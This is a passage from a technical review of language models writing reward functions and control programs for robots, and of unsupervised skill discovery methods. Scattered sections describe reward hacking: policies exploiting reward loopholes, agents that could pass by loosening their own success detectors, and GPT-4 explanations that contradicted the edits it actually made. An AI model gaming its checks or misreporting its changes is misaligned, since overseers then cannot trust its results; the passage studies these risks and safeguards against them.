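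Good scores in simulation do not guarantee equally good results on a physical robot. *HuGo* (2026) used a language model to write control programs, rather than rewards, for a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. For each of two tasks, it took the three programs that did best in simulation and ran each one 15 times on the robot. The best program for each task succeeded in 93.3% and 66.7% of trials respectively, close to the simulated rates, but others transferred less well. One cause was the separate walking controller, which followed small speed commands less reliably on the robot than in simulation. An engineer should therefore test several of the top candidates on the robot, not only the one that scored best in simulation.

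Researchers can also test a reward on real data before running any policy on the robot. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) describes a test in which people steered a real robot through three tasks, with some successes and some failures. As in CARD's screening test, a good reward should give the successful recordings a higher average per step. The generated rewards ranked the recordings correctly about 96.5% of the time. This check is safe and takes little effort, but people don't steer a robot the way a policy exploiting a loophole would, so the recordings are unlikely to contain the behaviour that a bad reward would encourage.

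### ENPIRE: writing the reward on the robot

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) moved the whole loop onto physical robots. It gave coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs, control of up to eight stations with two robot arms each. The agents first build ways to detect success and to reset the scene. They then try different ways of training or programming the robot and keep what works.

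The reward is sparse, so the agents don't have to shape it. Recognising success is the hard part, because it has to be inferred from cameras and force readings instead of read from a simulator. One detector had to determine whether a zip tie was fastened, meaning its strap had passed through the head.

People recorded a few minutes of labelled successes and failures, specified how accurate the detector had to be, and limited its delay to 150 milliseconds. The robot's policy chooses a new action every 33 milliseconds, so a detector at this limit reports success four or five actions late. With a delay of a second, about 30 actions would pass, and it would be hard to tell which had earned the reward.

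The agent used SAM3, a model that outlines objects named in text, to find the strap and the head. It tried different wordings, cropped the images and used depth to remove the background. To meet the time limit, it converted the model to a faster format and processed several objects at once. The final detector checks the geometry from two cameras, because a strap that lies in front of the head can look threaded from one angle.

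Requiring both views to agree reduces false successes but misses more real ones. Suppose each camera mistakes 10% of loose ties for fastened ones and recognises 95% of fastened ones, and that their errors are independent. Together they would accept only 1% of loose ties, but the share of fastened ties they recognise would fall to about 90%. People therefore have to specify both *precision*, the share of reported successes that are real, and *recall*, the share of real successes that the detector finds.

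The final test used a separate set of labelled examples, and the agent could not train on them or change the scoring method. But it could study the detector's failures on them, so a second set that the agent never sees would give a more reliable score.

The agents also wrote the code for resets and safety limits, and people reviewed it and asked for improvements. After a failed attempt to insert a graphics card, for example, the reset program finds the card, pulls it out and moves it back to a starting position. Resets often place the robot just before the hardest step, such as holding a pin above its hole, which makes a sparse reward much easier to reach. If the robot leaves its permitted range of movement, the attempt counts as a failure and the scene resets. The controller also limits how hard the gripper can squeeze, so a bad contact stalls the robot instead of breaking something.

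With eight stations, the agents took about 40 minutes to reach a nearly perfect success rate at inserting pins, compared with more than an hour and a half with one station. Xiao and colleagues report 99% success on their hardest tasks, but each trial allows eight retries. If the attempts were independent, a policy that succeeded on a little over 40% of them would also reach 99%. The retries are still useful, since a robot in a factory can also try again.

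The gap between simulation and hardware also affected the agents' own programs. All three coding agents tested could write a program to push a T-shaped block into place in simulation, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and the block's movements varied between attempts.

The agents cannot alter the detector once the second stage begins. This stops them from raising their scores by loosening the test, but any remaining mistake will affect every policy they train. General-purpose judges would not be a safe replacement. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li et al.) cites a benchmark on which the best of 13 failure detectors based on vision-language models had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. A detector built for one task can do better, but someone should still watch a sample of the attempts it accepts, particularly after the policy has learned a new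 way of moving.

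## What reward writing shows about a model's grasp of physical bodies

An agent's *embodiment* is the body it controls, including its joints, limbs, sensors and physical limits. GPT-4 has never controlled a body, but it wrote reward functions that trained simulated hands to pour from a kettle and spin a pen. Whether these results show that GPT-4 understands hands depends on how much it contributed to them.

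| Ability | Example: pouring from a kettle | What supplies it in Eureka |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the movement | Hold the kettle and the bucket, and bring the spout to the bucket | The task description and GPT-4 |
| Knowing which physical quantities matter | The distance from spout to bucket, and from the fingers to each handle | GPT-4, choosing from variables in the code |
| Producing the motor commands | 52 numbers at every step, for two hands | PPO, by trial and error in the simulator |

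A successful reward shows that the model can pick out the quantities that matter and combine them in a form the learner can use. It doesn't directly show whether the model can produce motor commands, because GPT-4 never issues any. *Language Movement Primitives* describes the same gap, in which a general-purpose model may identify that the robot should pick up the sponge without being able to specify how its joints should move. Even the choice of quantities can depend on human help. In Language to Rewards, GPT-4 often left out the reward for reaching for the drawer handle when it had no template to fill in.

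### The case for understanding

Eureka used one general prompt for 10 robots, from a pole on a cart with a single motor command to a pair of hands with 52, so GPT-4 had to work out what mattered for each one. For a robot arm opening a cabinet, GPT-4 rewarded how close the gripper was to the handle, how close the two fingers were to the handle, and how far the drawer had opened. Genetic programming would have had to find that combination by chance, whereas GPT-4 evidently knew something about how grippers and drawers work together.

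The Eureka rewards also generally scored behavior differently from human-written ones. Ma and colleagues scored every step of a training run with both the Eureka reward and the reference reward, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. Most correlations on the nine Isaac tasks were weak, and they tended to be weaker on harder tasks. A few were negative even though the Eureka reward produced the better policy. Ma and colleagues conclude that Eureka can discover principles of reward design that may contradict human intuition.

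However, a negative correlation can arise without a new principle. Suppose an arm starts 80 centimetres from a handle and halves the distance at each step. One reward measures closeness (the negative of the remaining distance), and another measures progress (the distance covered in that step).

| Step | Remaining distance | Closeness reward | Progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 m | −0.40 | 0.40 |
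| 2 | 0.20 m | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.10 m | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.05 m | −0.05 | 0.05 |

Both rewards teach the arm to reach the handle, and their correlation on this trajectory is exactly −1.

One of the negatively correlated rewards that Ma and colleagues print also looks more like a mistake than a discovery. It is for the hand that turns an object to a target orientation, and its correlation with the reference reward is −0.26. Its rotation component is

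exp(−0.5 · min(d, 1 − d)),

where d is the product of the object's quaternion and the target's. When the object is correctly oriented, d is either 1 or −1, because each orientation has two quaternions. The component is 1.00 in the first case and 1.65 in the second. It is also 1.00 when the object is turned 180 degrees away from the target (d = 0). A policy can still learn from it, since the reward rises steadily as d goes from 0 to −1. Nobody would choose this formula on purpose, but it scored 1.45 times the reference reward's gain over the sparse reward.

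The cabinet reward, which has a correlation of −0.30, uses sensible quantities but scales them very unevenly. Its drawer term, exp(20 × opening), reaches about 2,440 when the task counts as solved, while the other two terms never exceed 1. Eureka's prompt includes a warning against components of such different sizes.

### Starting from a human reward

Ma and colleagues also ran Eureka on several of the two-handed tasks with a human-written reward in place of its own first draft. This version beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka on all of them. They suggest that people generally know which variables matter, since that is mostly common sense, but are less good at building a reward from them, which takes experience with reinforcement learning.

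Two of the printed edits fit this hypothesis, because GPT-4 kept the same variables and changed only how the reward used them. On the kettle task, one round of revision raised success from 11% to 91%. The human reward subtracts the total distance of the right hand's fingers from the kettle's handle, and of the left hand's fingers from the bucket's handle. Once both totals fall below 0.7, it adds a bonus for pouring:

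0.5 − 2d,

where d is the distance from the spout to the bucket's handle. If d is 0.4 metres, this "bonus" is −0.3, so the hands lose reward at the moment they come close enough to take hold. The left hand's total averaged 0.88 during training, just outside the limit. That is what one would expect from hands that had learned to stay away, though the left hand may simply have failed to get closer.

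GPT-4 changed the bonus to 5(1 − 2d), which equals 1 at the same distance, and made the penalties for finger distance much weaker. Taking hold now earns extra reward unless the spout is more than half a metre from the bucket's handle. In its explanation, GPT-4 wrote only that the old bonus was small and that the terms needed balancing, not that taking hold could lower the reward.

The other edit is for a task in which one hand throws an object to the other. With d as the object's distance from its goal and θ as the error in its rotation, the two rewards are:

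- Human: exp(−10d − 0.2θ)
- GPT-4: exp(−12.5d − 0.1θ)

GPT-4 wrote that it would leave the distance component unchanged and make the reward more sensitive to rotation. But it changed the distance component and halved the weight on rotation. The success rate rose from 33% to 64%, probably because the success test checks only whether the object is within 3 centimetres of its goal and ignores rotation.

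The human-initialised runs are therefore good evidence that the human rewards had the right components in the wrong proportions, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 knew the right proportions. Each edit was the best of a round of drafts, and GPT-4's explanations missed or contradicted the changes that seem to have helped.

### How much the names give away

Eureka's prompt includes code with variables named `kettle_spout_pos` and `fingertip_pos`. Someone who has read about kettles can guess how to use them without knowing anything about the simulated hand.

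Removing variable names often leaves the same information available in another form. The MuJoCo humanoid's code has a list of numbers instead of named variables, but a comment explains what each number represents, including the height of the torso and the angle of each knee. GPT-4's success there shows that it can use a reference table, but doesn't rule out the objection. Cardenoso and Caarls withheld the source code, but their written descriptions of the robots still explained the quantities.

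In the best published example of a model writing rewards without variable names, Ma and colleagues used human feedback to teach a humanoid robot to run. GPT-4 wrote the rewards using numbered entries in the robot's list of observations. It found the forward speed, torso height and measure of uprightness, which the code lists individually, but did worse with quantities that the code supplies in blocks.

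The comments in GPT-4's code describe running sensibly, but the numbers the code reads don't match them. GPT-4 added a penalty for having both feet off the ground, which checks whether entries 54 and 55 are zero. If you count through the published code with 21 joints, these entries are the forces at the first two joints, and the force sensors don't start until entry 75. GPT-4 also rewarded "alternating leg movements" using the difference between the first two joint angles. These joints aren't named in the code, but the first two in the MuJoCo humanoid's table are both in the abdomen.

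Field and colleagues had a related problem with their touch-sensitive hand. Rewards generated with Eureka's original prompt often had syntax errors or variables of the wrong type until the researchers listed every available variable with its name and type. Like Haiku's mistakes in MiniGrid, these are failures to use the interface, and they are little evidence either way of what a model knows about hands. They do show that writing a working reward depends heavily on the model being told exactly what can be measured.

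### What training and search contribute

GPT-4 can ask for forward speed without knowing how a humanoid shifts its weight, because PPO discovers that in the simulator.

Training can't account for everything, because the choice of reward also matters. The eight button-pressing rewards in BIRD's example gave very different results with the same simulator and learner. A good reward contains information the learner needs about which outcomes and intermediate steps to prefer, but a person can know that without being able to predict how a particular body will achieve them.

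GPT-4 was poor at such predictions in the running experiment. Its first reward function rewarded forward speed and penalised falling and wasted energy, and the humanoid learned to move in forward squat jumps. After a person pointed this out, GPT-4 rewarded alternating legs, and the humanoid waddled with its torso close to the ground. The next version made it hop on one foot. GPT-4 could suggest a fix for each fault once someone had described it, but it didn't foresee the next one. It had a similar limit in DrEureka, where its ranges for physical properties mostly failed until a program measured what a trained policy could handle.

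Search hides how often the model writes a bad reward. If only one draft in 20 were good, a search with 80 independent drafts would still have a 98% chance of including at least one good draft (1 − 0.95⁸⁰), and its final score would be much the same as if every draft were good. First drafts are therefore better evidence of what a model knows. Eureka's first drafts were worse than human-written rewards on average, while Text2Reward's mostly matched human-written rewards on simpler tasks.

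Language models also depend on testing when they write robot programs. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes ASPIRE, a system whose agents write and repair code for robot arms. Average success rose from 14% to 62% when the agents could run their programs, inspect the failures and reuse earlier fixes. An evolutionary search added another 10 percentage points.

### What the model may have read

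A model might also write a good reward because it has seen one for the same task. The benchmarks' release dates make it unlikely that GPT-4 had memorised these files, but it could still have been familiar with the tasks. Ma and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that researchers had already used many of the Isaac tasks widely, which is why they checked how closely Eureka's rewards correlated with human ones. The two were most alike on simple tasks that are common in the literature. Ma and colleagues think human rewards for hard tasks are further from optimal, which leaves more room for different rewards. But the hard tasks were also less familiar, so GPT-4 may have been reproducing standard rewards where it knew them and improvising elsewhere. The correlations can't distinguish between these explanations.

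The argument from dates also no longer holds for newer models. The benchmarks' code has been public for years, and the Eureka paper prints many rewards with their scores. The training data of a model trained since then may include the task, the human reward and a better reward written by GPT-4. A strong result on the same 29 tasks today would therefore be weaker evidence of a model's understanding than GPT-4's result was in 2023. Failures are still informative, because having seen the answer should only help.

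### A reward for jumping

A task is a harder test when its obvious reward teaches the wrong behaviour. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used such a task to test programs that rewrite their own code. Each program calls a language model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, to write rewards for a simulated Unitree Go2 robot. The programs improved themselves on a walking task, and the researchers then asked the best ones for a reward that would make the robot raise its torso as high as possible.

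Using torso height as the reward, the obvious choice for teaching a robot to jump, always produced a robot that stood as tall as it could and stayed there. Jumping gets the torso higher, but the robot has to crouch first, which lowers the reward.

A robot rewarded at each step for the height of its torso doesn't discover that it should crouch before jumping, because training discourages the crouch before the robot has learned to jump from it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot crouches for 10 steps with its torso an average of 0.10 metres below standing height. It loses 10 × 0.10 = 1.0 in reward compared with standing still. If it then jumps and spends 20 steps in the air at an average of 0.13 metres above standing height, it gains 20 × 0.13 = 2.6, which more than makes up for the loss. But an untrained robot that crouches will usually straighten up again without jumping, so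 it loses the 1.0 and gains nothing.

A better reward has to make the crouch worthwhile, or at least not penalize it. For example, it could increase with upward speed and ignore downward speed, since the robot has to go down before it can jump. With that reward, however, the robot might also learn to bob up and down without leaving the ground. To write such a reward, a model needs some idea of how a legged body jumps, or at least the memory of a reward that worked for jumping.

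| Reward written by | Median score | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The starting program | 0.060 | Often no working reward |
| The default: torso height | 0.348 | Standing tall |
| Programs improved by a method customised by people | 0.348 | Often standing tall |
| Programs that could also rewrite their own method of improvement | 0.372 | Almost always jumping |

The test avoids one weakness of Eureka's results because the programs had to write the new reward without feedback from the jumping task, so no search on that task could have thrown out the bad drafts.

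Most of the rise in score from 0.060 to 0.372, however, would have come from writing a height reward that ran without errors. The starting program often used variables that don't exist, and the published improvements include a list of valid variables, warnings against inventing others, and typical weights for each kind of term. Only the last 0.024 of the rise separates jumping from standing. Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times, and the difference between the two kinds of improved program was not statistically significant.

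The behaviour is more informative than the score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote rewards for standing in one program and for jumping in another, so the surrounding instructions affected whether it found the better solution. This suggests that the model could connect jumping with a suitable reward, but not reliably. Jumping robots are a common subject of research, so one task can't show whether the model reasoned about the Go2's legs or repeated what others had done.

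### Experiments that would settle more

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change one source of help at a time and judge the model's first drafts. The experiments with the MuJoCo humanoid and the jumping task each do part of this.

One test is to rename the variables. The model would write rewards for the same task with ordinary names, meaningless ones such as `x17`, and misleading ones, such as the kettle's spout and handle swapped. It should also get recordings of the robot moving, because nobody could write a good reward from meaningless names alone. A model that understands the body could work out from the recordings that `x17` rises when the knee bends. With swapped names, it should notice that water comes out of the "handle".

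Researchers can test whether a model takes the body into account by altering the body, for example by locking one of a humanoid's knees. The model writes one reward for the normal body and another for the altered one, and researchers train each body with each reward. If the model takes the body into account, each body should perform better with the reward written for it. If both rewards work equally well on the altered body, PPO is adapting to the change, and the task doesn't test the model's knowledge of bodies.

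A test could change the physics by having the model write a reward for walking under the Moon's gravity, where a walker leaves the ground at a much lower speed. Before any training, the model should also predict how the gait will change and which of two rewards will work better. Correct predictions would be stronger evidence that it understands physical bodies than a good final score, because they could not have come from the simulator or the search.

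All three would need a comparison with human experts who get the same information. The surveys of reward designers suggest that people also find it hard to predict what a policy will do, so a model's failure may reflect the difficulty of the problem.

### Models that control the robot directly

Language to Rewards started from the observation that language models were poor at producing motor commands. In 2026, researchers began to report that the strongest models could control a robot arm directly, without a reward or training on the task.

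*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on all 42 tasks in the RoboDojo simulator, with 50 attempts at each. At each turn, Astra received three camera images and the positions of the robot's arms, and chose where each gripper should go next. Ordinary software then planned a path and turned it into joint commands, 25 times a second. This work includes *inverse kinematics*, which means finding the joint angles that put the gripper in a given place. Astra got no depth measurements or exact object positions, and it had no ready-made movements such as "pick up".

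Astra succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, more than any of the 40 published policies trained for robot control, the best of which reached 19.3%. The comparison isn't quite even, because Astra also received a text description of each task and its scoring stages. GPT-5.5 reached 0.9% with the same interface, so the planning software can't explain Astra's result.

The average hides very uneven results:

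| Task | Astra | Best trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arranging digits into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Building a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Inserting tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |
| Completing a set of matching tiles | 0% | 90% |

In the tile task, Astra could pick the tile that matched its opponent's play but never completed the task in 50 attempts. While building a tower, it knocked over the blocks already in place as it reached for the next one. It also missed objects on a moving conveyor belt. Zhang and colleagues point out that such failures could come from missing physical knowledge, but also from poor perception or the limits of the interface.

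*Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate these causes. It changed Astra's set-up one part at a time on 20 simulated tasks, with three attempts at each. When asked for joint angles instead of gripper positions, Astra often wrote its own inverse kinematics program. It produced angles directly only about 30% of the time, mostly for simple or repeated movements, and it succeeded less often when it had to work without such a program.

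Removing the robot's wrist camera cut Astra's success rate from 65% to 30%, while sharper images raised it from 65% to 83%. Wu and colleagues conclude that Astra depends more on judging where things are than on working out how the arm should move. With the best settings, it succeeded on 83.3% of the full RoboLab-120 benchmark, compared with 57.1% for the strongest earlier system. It also succeeded in 15 of 20 trials on a real robot. These success rates aren't comparable with RoboDojo's because the tasks and settings differ.

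Astra had more trouble with time. It chose similar target positions whether the robot had a few steps to reach them or many. Its success rate also fell from 58% to 52% when it had to plan the next movement before the current one had finished, which requires predicting where the arm will be. That is a difference of only four attempts out of 60, so the evidence for this weakness is thin.

These results overturn the broad version of the 2023 premise. A current model can choose a sequence of gripper positions well enough to complete many tasks, and an engineer may not need a reward for those. The evidence still fits the narrower claim that language models are poor at setting joint commands themselves. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to address this weakness, in which a coding agent learns tasks on several kinds of robot by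 trial and error, without demonstrations of the actions.

Running on rough ground or spinning a pen requires the body to react to each contact within a fraction of a second. Astra's 4% success rate on RoboDojo's precision tasks, and its trouble with moving objects, suggest that it is not close to reacting this way by choosing one target at a time. A policy trained with a reward can react at every step, and the model that wrote the reward doesn't have to be able to produce those reactions itself.

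## From one task to a varied set of skills without supervision

A Eureka search takes a task and a fitness function and returns a single policy, such as one that makes a robot hand spin a pen. *Unsupervised skill discovery* starts with a body and a simulator, without a task or fitness function, and trains the agent to perform many behaviours that nobody specified. Each behaviour is a *skill*, and together they make up the agent's repertoire.

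A reward search could also build a set of skills one task at a time. At 80 training runs per task, 100 tasks would take 8,000 runs, or up to 100 days on the machine that Ma and colleagues used. More processors would shorten the training, but somebody would still have to list the tasks and write a test for each.

### A reward for being easy to identify

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, proposed a reward that refers to no task. Their method, DIAYN, trains a single policy that receives a label z along with the state. The program draws the label at random at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. A second network, the classifier, looks at each state and estimates q(z|s), the probability that the agent is following label z. At each step the agent earns

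log q(z|s) − log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that label.

With four equally likely labels, p(z) is 0.25. The table gives the reward in *nats*, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

| Classifier's probability for the correct label | Reward |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −1.61 |

If the classifier does no better than chance, the agent gets no reward. The agent gets more reward by going to different states under different labels, while the classifier gets better at telling those states apart.

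Subtracting log p(z) keeps the reward above zero whenever the classifier does better than chance. Without this term, the reward would be −0.11 per step even when the classifier gave the correct skill a probability of 0.90, so an agent that could end its episode by falling over could increase its total reward by falling early.

The formula comes from the *mutual information* between states S and labels Z:

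I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S).

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing a state, which is log 4 = 1.39 nats here, and H(Z|S) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Their difference is the mutual information, which equals the average of log p(z|s) − log p(z) over the labels and the states they lead to. Computing the true p(z|s) would mean summing over everything each skill might do, so DIAYN uses the classifier's estimate. An inaccurate estimate can only lower the average, so the average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information. An average of 1.28 nats means the four skills are about as easy to tell apart as e^1.28 = 3.6 perfectly distinct ones.

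DIAYN also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can while staying recognisable. A skill that acts randomly near the states another skill visits will sometimes enter them, and the classifier may then mistake one skill for the other. The randomness therefore pushes skills towards states that are further apart.

All labels stay equally likely to be drawn throughout training. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learned which labels to draw, and it drew labels more often if their skills were already distinct. The other skills got little training, and soon the method was drawing only a handful of labels.

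A simulated half-cheetah, a flat two-legged runner, learned to run forwards and backwards at several speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged ant learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, though never in a straight line. In several benchmarks, one of the skills already solved the official task. Finding that skill still requires scoring each one with the official reward. Training the best skill further on the official reward was faster than starting from scratch, but this comparison leaves out the time spent on the earlier unsupervised training.

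### Why distinct skills can be useless

Suppose the ant has four skills, which are leaning one centimetre north, south, east and west. A classifier that reads exact positions can tell which skill the ant is using, so the ant earns the maximum reward of 1.39 per step. It would earn the same reward if it walked 10 metres in each direction instead, because mutual information measures whether skills differ but not by how much.

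Eysenbach and colleagues recognised that even a slight difference makes two skills distinguishable, and hoped that random actions would make the skills differ more. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) reports that methods based on mutual information still often settle on simple, static behaviours. Rewarding the agent for reaching new states doesn't solve the problem either, because a robot with many joints can keep finding new combinations of joint angles without going anywhere.

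METRA rewards distance. A network φ maps each state to a point in a small space, such as a plane, and the label z is now a direction in that space. The reward is

(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z,

which is how far one step moved the point in the direction z. To stop φ from inflating the reward by stretching the map, METRA lets one simulator step move the point by at most 1. The distance between two points therefore can't exceed the *temporal distance* between the two states, the smallest number of steps that it takes to get from one to the other.

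The rewards along a trajectory cancel in the same way as potential-based bonuses. Leaving out discounting, the total is

(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z,

where s_T is the last state. Unlike the final potential in reward shaping, the final point doesn't count as zero, and getting it as far as possible in the direction z is the agent's whole objective.

If the ant can reach its leaning pose in five steps, leaning earns it at most 5 in total. Walking to a place that takes at least 200 steps to reach can earn up to 200. The map has few dimensions, so training uses them for the changes that take longest to make, which for the ant are changes in location rather than pose.

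Park and colleagues derive this by changing how mutual information compares probability distributions. The usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, stops growing once two skills visit separate states. They replace it with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, so it keeps growing as the states get further apart.

The METRA paper compares its method with 11 earlier ones on five simulated robots and scenes. METRA was the only one that learned to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid in varied directions using only camera images. It can also reach a chosen goal state without further training, by setting z to the direction on the map from the current state to the goal. One weakness is that distances on the map are the same in both directions, whereas falling over takes fewer steps than getting up.

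Instead of using temporal distance, *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) rewards each skill for going to regions that the other skills rarely visit, and adds a separate reward for exploring within a skill.

### Steering the variety with a language model

METRA has no information about which behaviours a person would want. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2025) reports that a simulated cheetah trained with METRA from camera images flipped over in more than 70% of episodes. Rolling covers ground about as well as running in the simulator, but it could damage a real robot.

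The FoG method multiplies METRA's reward by a score f(s′), which is 1 if the new state is acceptable and usually 0 if it isn't. When the robot's measurements are available, ChatGPT or Claude writes f as code. For the cheetah, the code checks whether the body has tipped by more than 90 degrees. When only images are available, f depends on whether CLIP, a model that matches images with text, rates each image as closer to "agent stands normally" or "agent flips over".

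Of the seven methods tested, FoG produced the cheetah that flipped least often, and it covered about as much ground as METRA's. When Yang and colleagues trained an agent on CLIP's scores alone, it learned only static poses. The scores were therefore too noisy to use as a reward but accurate enough to filter one. A hand-written rule worked better than CLIP for keeping robots out of a forbidden area, which is easy to define, but worse for preventing flips.

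Multiplying by f stops the rewards from cancelling along a trajectory. In principle, a cheetah could roll backwards without a penalty, run forwards for a reward, and repeat, much like the agent that rode its bicycle in circles. The low rate of flips and the wide coverage suggest that this didn't happen.

*Language Guided Skill Discovery* (Rho, Li and colleagues, 2024) changes the distance instead. GPT-4 Turbo describes each state in words, and a second model turns each description into a vector. The language distance between two states is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. The reward has the same form as METRA's, but a step can move the point on the map by at most the language distance between the states before and after it. The agent earns nothing for a step that leaves the description unchanged, so the person who writes the prompt decides which differences between states count.

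In the main test, a robot arm started as far as possible from a cube. GPT-4 Turbo was prompted to describe the gap between the arm and the cube until the cube moved, and from then on only how far the cube had moved. Across 200 randomly chosen skills, the arm moved the cube 0.5 metres on average, five times as far as with the next best method. DIAYN and another method based on mutual information failed to move it.

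The prompt gave this method a large advantage. Describing the gap first and the cube's movement second is close to a shaped reward for pushing the cube, whereas the other methods had to find variety in every measurement of the arm and cube. Those methods could have had a similar hint, since DIAYN's classifier can work from only part of the state, such as the cube's position. Without a comparison that includes this hint, it is unclear how much of the fivefold gain came from the language model rather than from the person who knew the cube mattered.

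Language also makes the finished skills easier to use. Rho and colleagues trained another network to pick a skill based on a description such as "The object is located at [0.3, 0.2]". The arm then moved the cube to six requested positions.

### Letting a language model propose the tasks

A language model can also supply the missing list of tasks. In ELLM, a 2023 method from Yuqing Du and colleagues, a language model suggests goals while the agent explores. Rho and colleagues describe the reward as depending on how close the current state is in meaning to a suggested goal. The tests were in game-like worlds where the agent chooses from a short list of high-level actions, so they don't show whether the method works for controlling joints.

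*RoboGen* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to propose tasks for a given robot and object, such as heating a bowl of soup in a microwave. GPT-4 then lists the other objects that the scene needs, chooses their sizes and positions, and divides the task into subtasks. For each subtask, it selects reinforcement learning, motion planning or another kind of optimisation, and if it selects reinforcement learning, it also writes a reward function. RoboGen runs the chosen method eight times per subtask and starts the next subtask from the end state with the highest reward. A flawed reward can therefore give the next subtask a bad starting point.

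Zhao, Weber and Wermter (2024) dealt with this risk directly in *Agentic Skill Discovery*. Their language model proposes tasks for a robot arm at a table with several objects and a drawer. It writes both the success tests and the rewards, and a search like Eureka's then improves the rewards. Zhao and colleagues point out that this makes the model both "player" and "referee", so its mistakes in a test can mislead the search.

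Zhao and colleagues fix the success tests before the search and have a separate vision-language model, GPT-4V, check the behaviours that pass. GPT-4V doesn't check the ones that fail, partly to save money. They also argue that wrongly rejecting a skill does less harm than wrongly accepting one, because an accepted skill enters the library and later tasks build on it.

### OMNI-EPIC: building on earlier tasks

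Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, tested a longer version of this loop. Their system keeps an archive of the tasks that its agents have learned or failed, starting with three that people wrote. In each round:

1. A language model reads some related tasks from the archive and proposes a new one that should be interesting and learnable.
2. It writes code for the simulated world, the reward and a success test.
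3. A second prompt compares the task with similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly new.
4. A new agent starts from the policy for the most similar learned task and trains on the new one.
5. If the success test fails, the model revises the task or its reward a limited number of times. The task then enters the archive as a success or a failure.

The robot could only move forwards or backwards, turn, jump or stay still, so the tasks required little motor control. In one published run, agents learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the system rejected one as uninteresting. After separate policies had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both, and an agent learned to cross that too. Another agent failed to push a box across a moving platform, and later platform tasks left out the box.

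Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to judge whether agents had completed their tasks, and the generated success tests matched their judgments 72.7% of the time. If the disagreements were spread evenly, about four of the 16 successes would be open to dispute. Faldor and colleagues argue that the tests are less exposed to reward hacking than the rewards, because agents don't train on the tests. But the tests determine which tasks enter the archive and when a failed task needs revision, so a lenient test can still admit a task that the agent hasn't learned to do properly.

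Training accounts for much of the cost of such systems. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey by Li and colleagues, reports that a full run of Eurekaverse, which uses a language model to write training environments, costs about $15 in model fees but takes about 24 hours on eight A6000 GPUs.

### Specifying skills that fit together: SCALAR

Learned skills are more useful if an agent can combine them. In *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a person sets a goal, and a language model reads the game's manual and works out which skills lead to that goal. For each skill, the model writes *preconditions*, which must hold before the skill can start, and *effects*, which hold afterwards. For example, the preconditions for making a stone pickaxe might be having two pieces of wood, three of stone and a nearby table, and the effect is having the pickaxe.

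An ordinary planning program uses these descriptions to put the skills in order. To make the stone pickaxe, the agent must first gather wood, place a table, make a wooden pickaxe and mine stone. The language model also writes a test for when each skill is complete and a reward function for training it. The sample function gives a reward for obtaining the pickaxe, plus 0.01 times the reduction in the distance to the table. This distance bonus would be potential-based if it included the discount factor.

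To practise a new skill, the agent first carries out the earlier ones, and all of them keep training together. The earlier skills need this extra training because SCALAR counts an intermediate skill as learned at only a 30% success rate. If five skills in a row each worked that often, the agent would finish the sequence about once in 400 attempts. Training the skills together also discourages shortcuts that cause trouble later, such as reaching the iron with low health and an enemy nearby.

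The model's descriptions are often wrong at first. After the first successes, it compares each description with what the agent did and corrects it. Its initial plan was to collect 19 pieces of wood, 11 of stone and three of iron before looking for a diamond, but the agent needed only nine, five and one.

Zabounidis and colleagues tested SCALAR against six reinforcement learning baselines in the survival game Craftax and its simpler version, Craftax-Classic. Each method trained for a billion game frames, and the results are averages over five seeds. The plant and diamond tasks are in Craftax-Classic.

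| Task | Best baseline | SCALAR | Without saved states | Also without corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat a plant | 55.3% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 0.0% |
| Collect a diamond | 46.9% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 67.3% |
| Enter the dungeon | 96.5% | 58.4% | 58.9% | 22.9% |
| Enter the Gnomish Mines | 0.0% | 9.1% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The saved states are snapshots taken when a skill's preconditions first hold, so the agent can practise a late skill without replaying all the earlier ones. In the Gnomish Mines, removing them accounts for most of the drop from 9% to 0%, lowering the figure from 9.1% to 1.3%. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute the drop to removing the corrections, but the last column shows results with both removed. The corrections matter far more for eating a plant, where the agent has to stay alive for about 600 steps while the plant grows. The manual doesn't explain how to do this, and the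 model learned it from successful episodes.

The baselines did not have the manual, and they earned rewards for every achievement in the game, including many that don't lead to diamonds. SCALAR's lead therefore reflects both its knowledge of the game and its narrower goal. But the narrower goal also led SCALAR to skip fights that weren't required for entering the dungeon, and Zabounidis and colleagues think the baselines did better there because they had learned to fight along the way.

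"Skill" has a different meaning in some recent systems. In *ASPIRE* (2026), skills are robot programs that agents can reuse on other tasks and robots, not policies learned from a reward.

### How to measure a repertoire

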